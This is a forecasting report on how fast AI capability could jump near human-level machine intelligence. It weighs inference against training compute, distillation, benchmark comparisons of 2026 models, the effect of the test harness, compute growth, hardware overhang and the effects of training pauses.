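| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 2.2 times (tokens) | 14 times (tokens) | No estimate |

On tasks where running a model for longer can make up for less training, a laboratory with half the training compute could catch up by spending two to four times as much on running its model. That is a modest price for work as valuable as HLMI's. A laboratory with a tenth of the training compute would have to spend 10 to 100 times as much, which might be acceptable for developing a new drug but not for answering customers' emails.

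### An example with a tenth of the training compute

The last row of the table comes from the newest measurement, which Ruiloba Portilla published in August 2026. He grouped published results by the models' estimated training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

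However, a smaller model needs less compute for each token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for one token is close to the square root of the compute used in training. The weaker model would then need about a third as much compute per token as the stronger model, and only about 4.5 times as much in total to do the test.

The rule implies that the weaker model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to take the test and the stronger one 3.5 × 10¹⁷. Training the weaker model took 9 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOP, enough to cover its extra inference for about seven million runs of the test. The weaker model therefore uses less total compute if a laboratory wants answers to a few thousand research questions, but if the laboratory wants to serve the whole economy, the extra inference will eventually use more compute than the lighter training saved.

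The stronger model can also reason for longer. It reached 70% with fairly little reasoning, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Scores also stopped rising beyond a certain amount of reasoning. Extra inference might therefore let a laboratory with a tenth of the training compute reach a fixed standard, but it wouldn't let that laboratory keep up with a rival that had the full amount and used the same methods.

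A weaker model that met MTAIR's definition of HLMI by reasoning for longer would be HLMI, and the training requirement would turn out to have been lower than previously thought. Davidson allows for this in his takeoff model, where very large amounts of compute for running AI can bring full automation sooner.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain models from different companies, Ruiloba Portilla relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and the available tests favour science and questions with checkable answers. He also compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second of which used nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, so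 longer reasoning widened the gap. On tau2-bench, however, the smaller model gained at least as much per token. The larger model generally made better use of extra reasoning on the harder tests, which is some evidence against the idea that a weaker system could reach HLMI by reasoning for longer.

### Where extra inference doesn't help

Making many attempts helps most when a program can check the answers. In programming, where automatic tests can reject bad solutions, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They had low confidence in this figure because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and on an easier set of maths problems the gains eventually stopped. When the model could submit only ten of its solutions, extra inference could make up for at most a tenfold reduction in training, which took 28 times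 as much inference.

Most paid work is closer to the second case or worse. A model might write 100 business strategies, one of them excellent, but nobody can run 100 companies for five years to find out which. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Some work, such as surgery, allows only one attempt, so a model can't try many times and keep the best result.

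For repeated attempts to help, the model must also have some chance of succeeding at the task. Another hundred attempts at the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time would probably have achieved little. Epoch AI similarly argues that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference.

Missing knowledge is one reason for such failures. Villalobos and Atkinson's usual exchange rate excludes tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model can't deduce the safe dose of a drug it has never read about. A search engine may supply the dose, but not an insight that nobody has written down. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common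 tasks use up their capacity. If HLMI needed to do many such tasks, a laboratory with only enough compute to train a smaller model might have no way to make up for the missing abilities.

Time is the remaining obstacle. If a model needs 15 times as much reasoning, it might answer a caller after 30 seconds instead of two. Running attempts in parallel avoids the delay only when they don't depend on one another. A negotiator, for example, has to hear the reply to one offer before making the next. In such cases the weaker model, like a slow brain emulation, can do the work but not on time.

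### When chips for inference are short too

We have assumed so far that the laboratory has as much inference compute as it wants. In practice it would probably train and run its models on the same kinds of chips, so a shortage of training compute would also mean a shortage of inference compute.

Suppose that a laboratory with the full amount of hardware could run HLMI on a million tasks at once. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips could handle 100,000 tasks if each needed the same compute. If its weaker model needed between 4.5 and 32 times as much compute per task, it could handle only about 3,000 to 22,000. Its work would be as good as the larger laboratory's, but it could do at most about 2% as many tasks at once. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise predicts that relying more on inference will reduce how many copies a developer can run and make the first human-level systems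 more expensive.

Spare capacity is also hard to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI scaling* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them.

A laboratory can divide a fixed amount of compute more or less wisely. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a simple rule. If β orders of magnitude of training can replace α orders of magnitude of inference, the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance is to spend this share on training:

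share spent on training = α ÷ (α + β)

Jones's rate gives 54%, and Ord's gives 60%. A laboratory that already splits its compute roughly this way has little to gain from moving chips between training and running models. It can recover a lot only if it had been devoting far too much compute to one of them, or if it needs HLMI-level work on just a few tasks.

### What distillation can and can't recover

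Distillation avoids the extra compute of running a model for longer, because the smaller model learns to give good answers without long reasoning or repeated attempts. Epoch AI considers distillation an important reason why the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. But heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Distillation also probably can't give strong general abilities to a model below some minimum size.

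Ordinary distillation cannot help produce the first HLMI, since there is no HLMI to imitate. Once one laboratory has HLMI, however, others with less compute may be able to train imitations on its outputs, so the first laboratory's lead could be short even if the initial jump was large.

A laboratory can use its own model as the teacher. It lets the model reason for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of about the same size to produce them quickly. It then repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, by training its network to imitate the results of its own search. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for doing this with language models are in place, because good reasoning has become so cheap to generate, but his data can't show whether any company has made the cycle work. The method would also use compute, which counts as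 training compute if it goes into producing training data, and the laboratory would still need a way to recognise the best answers.

### How close cheaper models came in 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price per token. By OpenAI's own figures, Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a programming test, and came within 2.1 percentage points of it in operating a computer, at about a seventh of the cost, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. Astra scored higher on a test of scientific research, at 68.1%, but cost $23.80 per task. On the same test, Sol cost $5.47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.21, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra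 performance*.

Independent test results mostly match OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into its Intelligence Index. In its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), Sol scores one point below Astra on this index and costs $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. On a separate index of programming tests, Sol did slightly worse with more reasoning. It scored one point above Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting and two points below Astra at its highest.

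In a similar case earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task instead of $2.75. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports these results from Artificial Analysis's figures.

But the more expensive models were improving too. In November, OpenAI released new versions of both models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 points, level with the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September, at about 15% of its cost per task. The new Astra scored five points higher.

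Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are harder to compare. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra. In November, Opus 5.5 was about two points above GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis had changed its index in between, so the two leads aren't comparable. By November, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which led the index and was at least three points ahead of Opus 5.5.

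None of this shows that a model with a fifth of the *training* compute is nearly as good. The price of a token depends on the model's size, the chips' efficiency and the company's intended profit. A cheap model may even have used more training compute than an expensive one. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that training a smaller network on much more data could make a language model about five times cheaper to run at the same performance, but would take about 16 times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers have moved steadily in this direction. Better methods can also save training compute, as they apparently did for GPT-5, which Epoch AI discusses in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

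Sol also came after Astra. If OpenAI trained Sol partly on Astra's outputs, as would be natural, Sol's score shows how little compute a company needs to imitate a strong model it already has. A laboratory approaching HLMI with too little compute would have no such model to learn from.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI investigated and blamed the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,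 with a sixth as many output tokens.

That was a developer's test of its own model. In September, the organisation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness on games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

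| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The same trained model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could remember its earlier thinking, and the better result cost less. Good memory helped more than longer reasoning on these games, since Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

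A laboratory could therefore mistake a bad harness for a lack of training compute. If its system failed at long projects because the harness kept deleting its plans, a few weeks of programming might help more than ten times as many chips would. But once both laboratories have fixed their harnesses, the better-trained model is likely to be ahead again. On the Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this comparison.

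The benefit may be smaller in real jobs. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Also, an employee's difficulties rarely come from forgetting everything between actions.

### Measuring how much a laboratory can recover

Researchers could measure *r* with the same set of models they would use to measure the slope *s*. The smaller models must not learn from the full-compute model's outputs, since a laboratory that had never built that model couldn't use those outputs.

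Each model would attempt the same paid tasks with several inference budgets, from the full-compute model's usual amount up to perhaps 100 times as much. The laboratory should count these budgets in FLOP, because tokens from different models need different amounts of compute and prices include profit. It should also record how long each task takes. Some tasks should have answers that a program can check, and others should need expert judgment, unusual knowledge or a quick response. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't make this comparison with public results, which are too sparse once he divides them by training compute, number of tokens and release date. His data also leave out results from making repeated attempts and selecting among them.

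Suppose the full-compute model succeeds at 90% of the tasks. If the model with half the compute also reaches 90% on three times the budget, the laboratory has lost some money and speed but almost no capability. If its success rate stops at 75% and stays there at 100 times the budget, more chips for inference won't make up the difference. The tasks it still fails would show what only more training can provide. Repeating the experiment with a better harness would show how many of those failures came from the software around the model.

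## How the available compute could jump before high-level machine intelligence exists

A sudden rise in compute would make capability jump even if each tenfold increase in compute adds only the usual amount of capability, *s*. But compute for AI already grows so quickly that an increase has to be very large or very sudden to stand out from the trend.

### How fast compute grows now

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the true rate is between fourfold and sixfold. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved.

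*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Frontier training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

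The usual unit for comparing clusters is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI lists the largest single data centre at each date, and the table shows some of them. The figures from July 2026 onwards were projections when Epoch AI published them.

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
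| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |
| October 2027 | Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |

The record for computing power at a single AI data center has grown 3.3-fold a year, but unevenly. Colossus 2 should hold it for over a year, and then two new sites would more than triple it within about six weeks. The sites rank differently by electrical power, because some chips use less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

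Nobody can add ten times as much compute overnight, partly because power is limited. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. The largest sites also take up to two years to build, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

Money could also become a limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. It also reports that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But after looking at how Anthropic pays for its expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

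### A surge in spending on one training run

Davidson's fastest scenarios depend on a laboratory using a larger share of the world's chips. Better algorithms, cheaper computation and more spending all raise effective compute, and spending is the easiest to increase quickly. If HLMI is fairly easy to build, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI starts to automate much of the economy. A laboratory could then get most of the extra effective compute it needs for HLMI by increasing its share. In the fastest tenth of Davidson's simulations, AI goes from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in about ten months or less.

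The share of all chips used by a single run can't keep rising for long, because it can't exceed 100%. In a simple version of his model, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the share reaches its limit.

A single AI project still has some room to increase its compute by using more of the chips that already exist. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using the equivalent of about 1.7 million (9%), and five leading laboratories together about 6.1 million (30%). The largest single site had only 2%. A training run using ten times that site's chips would have needed almost a quarter of all the AI chips sold by then.

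A laboratory could rent many of those chips without waiting for anybody to build more. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. But this would be very expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Ten times the 2026 figure would be $500 billion, roughly half of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies now invest in AI infrastructure.

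The chips are also spread across different sites. A training run too large for the biggest site has to connect several campuses, which developers have done only at smaller scales. When Epoch AI launched its tracker of large data centres, it calculated that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if the trend continued, more than twice what Colossus 2 has.

If the leading laboratories take over most of the world's AI compute in the next few years, their compute can then grow only as fast as the total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The jump possible by this route is therefore shrinking, and would be very small if HLMI arrived after the laboratories had absorbed most of the supply.

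### Moving chips from users to training

A laboratory also has chips of its own that it isn't using for training. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and the rest to research and development. If OpenAI had stopped serving users altogether, it could at most have doubled its compute for research and development. By itself, that adds 0.3 times *s*.

The increase for a single training run could be larger, because final training runs take only part of a laboratory's research compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Suppose a laboratory uses 50% of its chips to serve users, 40% for experiments and 10% for its largest training run. If it closed its products, it could make that run six times as large, or ten times as large if it also stopped the experiments.

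Moving chips from users and experiments to a single training run is the quickest route, since the laboratory already controls the chips. But the laboratory would lose its revenue and annoy its users, of whom OpenAI has around a billion, and some might switch to rivals. It would also have to stop the experiments it uses to learn how to train the larger model. The chips that serve users may be spread across many small sites, with connections too slow for one large run. A laboratory would probably do this only if it was confident that the next model would be worth more than what it gave up.

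### Pooling by companies or a state

If the five laboratories had pooled all their chips at the end of 2025, they would have had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A government could pool even more by combining all the chips in its country. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If these shares apply to all chips sold by the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.5 million H100 equivalents, eight times OpenAI's total, and China had about 2 million.

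The increase could be proportionally larger in China, where chips are less concentrated. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, and a pool of all the country's chips would have been about fifteen times as large. Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

These are upper limits. Many of the chips are old, and different makers' chips need different software. Engineers would have to connect hundreds of sites that weren't designed to work together. Taking chips away from hospitals, banks and the armed forces would also disrupt their work. If a quarter of the American chips could be used for one run, it would have about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. That is still more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2, but the largest sites would grow by the same factor in about a year if the trend continues.

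### A new kind of chip

Chips improve steadily enough that a new generation rarely looks like a jump. For total compute to jump, somebody would have to invent a much faster chip and make a great many of them. Suppose a new chip is ten times as fast as existing ones and makes up 5% of the world's stock after a year. Total compute is then only about 45% higher than it would have been with ordinary chips. But if one laboratory bought all of the new chips, it would have about half as much compute as all the older chips combined.

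Shipments of one company's chips can grow quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the increase came from shipping more chips, although the chips were also about 20% more powerful on average.

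Laboratories need time to learn how to use new hardware. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which let chips do arithmetic faster but less precisely, took three to four years to become widespread. A laboratory that had spent those years adapting its software to a new chip could still surprise everyone else.

Peak speed can also understate an improvement. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity includes memory and the connections between chips, which limit how fast models run. These figures are only for running models, but a chip that removed such a limit in training could also increase usable compute by more than it increased peak speed.

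### The wait between large runs

Compute for the largest training run can jump even when the supply of chips grows smoothly, because laboratories train record-breaking models only occasionally. If compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that trains one such model every year uses five times as much compute each time, and a laboratory that waits two years uses 25 times as much.

Colossus 2 shows how large such a step can be. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Colossus 2 spent 90 days on one run, using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of its peak speed, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many. Companies don't disclose the compute of most frontier models, so a run larger than Grok 4's may already have taken place.

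Competition makes these steps smaller for the world as a whole. If five equally matched laboratories took turns setting the record, each once a year, each new record model would use only about 1.4 times as much compute as the one before. A laboratory can also make the steps smaller by testing its model during training and releasing intermediate versions. A tenfold step is therefore most likely when one laboratory is far ahead or when something has delayed all of them.

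### The hardware overhang argument

In the usual argument for a jump from a hardware overhang, AI makes little progress for years while computers get faster. Somebody then discovers the right algorithm and, because the necessary hardware already exists, immediately scales the system up or runs thousands of copies.

A participant in a 2019 forum discussion objected that a slightly worse system should come before high-level machine intelligence. This system would have worse algorithms or data, or less data, but could use the same spare hardware. Capability would then rise in steps, as it does for other technologies. The participant distinguished an overhang from cases with a threshold, such as an AI that becomes just good enough at hacking to take over other computers.

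Another participant replied that if the earlier system comes before the breakthrough, it lacks the idea that makes the hardware useful, so it can't exploit the overhang. If it comes after, it has already made the jump itself.

The reply works if a single idea lets researchers use the hardware they have. If they need twenty smaller improvements, and each lets them use a little more of it, there is no single point at which the usable compute jumps. Greenblatt also expects the first versions of a new approach to use compute very inefficiently. This weakens the reply too, because a version that needs a thousand times as much compute as a later one will leave little hardware to spare.

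Neither case fits HLMI that is limited by hardware, because the algorithm already exists and no further discovery is needed to put the chips to use. Large amounts of hardware can remain outside the training run only because other people own it, customers are using it or the law forbids its use. The routes in this section are ways of removing those obstacles.

In MTAIR's model, overhang enlarges a jump but doesn't cause one by itself. Martin and Eth reason that developers could approach HLMI slowly and use up the spare hardware along the way. But if capability jumps for some other reason, the new system can use all the spare hardware at once. Their reasoning is right as long as developers are free to use the hardware gradually, but a ban that prevents this and then ends on a particular day is itself a sudden change.

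As a comment on the AI Impacts blog points out, people have also used "overhang" to mean that running a model takes little compute compared with training it. This kind of overhang lets more copies run but doesn't make any copy more capable.

Some people have also cited overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly, before a large reserve of hardware builds up. In the reply on overhang from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in 2023, and that his later rush to build far more hardware showed it to be hollow. Building more hardware makes a reserve more likely unless the laboratories use the hardware as it arrives, but Altman's conduct doesn't refute the argument.

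### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually build up overhangs, other technologies should have shown sudden growth after wars or bans. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for such cases in several hundred graphs, from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, that found no good example. A good example would have shown a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then fast growth back to the old trend because the technology's main input had kept improving.

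The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, but engines kept improving. Jet engines were hard for private buyers to get until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. But few people have ever spent much money on making the fastest car, and somebody might have put a jet engine in one sooner if the record had mattered more.

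Progress in optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, since it paused and then returned to its trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the fourth generation of cable needed three major changes at once, while most new generations needed only one. Particle accelerators progressed in similar bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. These cases show that progress can be uneven, but they aren't evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

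The United States lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, after 13 years in which industry had become much more productive. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable alcohol prices from before and after the ban. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

People think differently about other technologies, such as nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that relaxing the rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, about as cheap as they were in the 1960s. They don't claim that prices would fall a millionfold to where the old trend might have taken them.

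The search is moderately good evidence against large overhangs. It covered many technologies, but very few had experienced the right kind of pause. A reader of the AI Impacts post also objects that research is the bottleneck for most technologies, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection applies fully when hardware is the last requirement for HLMI.

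Overinvestment can leave a different kind of overhang. Li (2026), in a paper published by the Federal Reserve, points out that the expansion of railways and canals in the 19th century left far more capital than the economy could use. If AI investors lost confidence, a laboratory with cash might likewise be able to buy a huge number of chips cheaply. It would have to buy them soon, because chips go out of date much faster than canals.

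### Whether a pause would build up compute

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the questions of whether laboratories could increase training compute as much as they liked after a pause, and whether somebody would evade the pause or suddenly end it. If a limit on training compute lasts and nobody can get around it, it doesn't matter how much the laboratories would have used without it.

The main argument that a pause would create a large overhang is that chips have other uses. People would still play video games and use existing AI models, so manufacturers would keep making better chips. A pause that limited only the largest training runs would also leave researchers free to look for more efficient algorithms, and might encourage them to.

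*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in 2023, argues that every input to AI progress responds to demand from the leading laboratories. If the laboratories stopped buying chips, manufacturers would invest less in research and new factories. AI Impacts adds that investors and talented people would leave a field whose future was in doubt, and that temporary rules tend to last. In the 1970s, for example, biologists temporarily halted recombinant DNA experiments, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which they relaxed only later. If laboratories need permission for each larger run after a pause, compute will rise in steps that the regulator chooses.

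One critic of the post calculated that laboratories could use about 32,000 times as much effective compute after a three-year pause. Better hardware would provide 64 times as much compute per dollar, better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and higher spending would add a factor of eight. If recent trends continued, the increase would be much smaller.

| Source of growth over three years | Critic's estimate | Recent trend |
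|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Algorithms | 64-fold | 32-fold |
| Spending on the largest cluster | 8-fold | 7-fold |
| All three together | 32,768-fold | about 500-fold |

The critic got the first figure by assuming that each of the next three generations of graphics card would be four times as good as the last. But the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13 months, so performance per dollar rose by only about a third each year. The figure for algorithms is based on the tenfold gain in two years that this report used earlier. The estimate for spending was about right.

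Longer training runs and other changes raise the total. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms had kept improving at the same rate as before, effective compute would have risen about 4,000-fold. That is only an eighth of the claimed increase, and it assumes the pause didn't slow either trend. If spending had stayed the same and algorithms had improved at half their usual rate on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would have risen about 13-fold.

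A three-year pause could therefore produce anything from a modest jump in available compute to a very large one, depending mainly on whether investment and research continued. If the hardware available for the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, a pause of about 17 months would produce a tenfold jump. If it grew only as fast as new chip sales, the pause would have to last about two and a half years.

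We can learn little from OpenAI's pauses in 2026 because they were so short. In August it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Two weeks of growth at the usual rate adds about 6% to training compute, far too little for an outsider to notice in the next model. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days after the hold ended, so the restarted run can't have contributed much to it.

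In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models again and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI released a better version of Astra in November, but it may have done most of the training before the pause, so the release doesn't show how long the pause lasted or whether any compute built up. Even a long pause at one company is a poor model of a general pause, because the company's rivals keep training and can rent the chips it doesn't use.

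### What a tenfold jump would do

Suppose a laboratory's best system can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and the compute available for its next training run rises tenfold within three months. Suppose also that the algorithms stay the same and that the share of tasks rises evenly with each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. If the effective FLOP gap is eight OOMs, the top of Davidson's range, the next system can do 30% of tasks. If the gap is four OOMs, his best guess, it can do 40%. If the gap is one OOM, the bottom of his range, it can do all of them, so the laboratory goes from a useful but limited system to HLMI in a single run.

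The range is just as wide for professional ability. If the first system is as good as the median accountant, the next one would be better than about 88% of accountants under Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At 4 standard deviations, the top of his range for Go, only about one accountant in 30,000 would be better than the system.

The jump would be small in both cases by AI Impacts' standard, which measures an advance by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving tenfold every two years, effective compute normally rises tenfold in about ten months. A tenfold jump in hardware would therefore bring forward about ten months of progress, whereas chess made five years of progress at once in 2007. The jump would be dramatic only if ordinary progress was already dramatic,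 or if *s* rose steeply just below HLMI.

### Signs that a jump is coming

Satellite images and building permits can reveal a large new data centre a year or more before it opens. But by September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker covered only 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Observers can also learn little from a site about how its owner will use the chips. New high-capacity links between distant campuses would be a better sign that somebody plans to train one model across those campuses.

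Another warning sign would be a single buyer ordering a large part of a chip manufacturer's output, or taking over several rivals' rental contracts within a few weeks, since that buyer could be preparing an unusually large run. A new chip would probably appear first in small shipments and software updates. Nvidia, for example, started shipping its Rubin chips before it reported any sales of them.

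A government that wanted to pool private clusters would probably need emergency powers or very large contracts, and either would be hard to keep secret for long. Before a pause ends, observers could look for laboratories reserving power and chips to use once it is over. They could also compare the largest permitted run with the capacity already installed, which would give an upper limit on how much larger runs could initially become.

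There would be the least warning if a laboratory moved chips it already had to a training run, though the run would still take weeks or months. Tighter usage limits, sudden price rises and cancelled products can be signs that it has taken chips away from serving customers, but they can also mean that it has too many customers. If the laboratory took the chips from its own experiments instead, customers would notice nothing until it released the new model.
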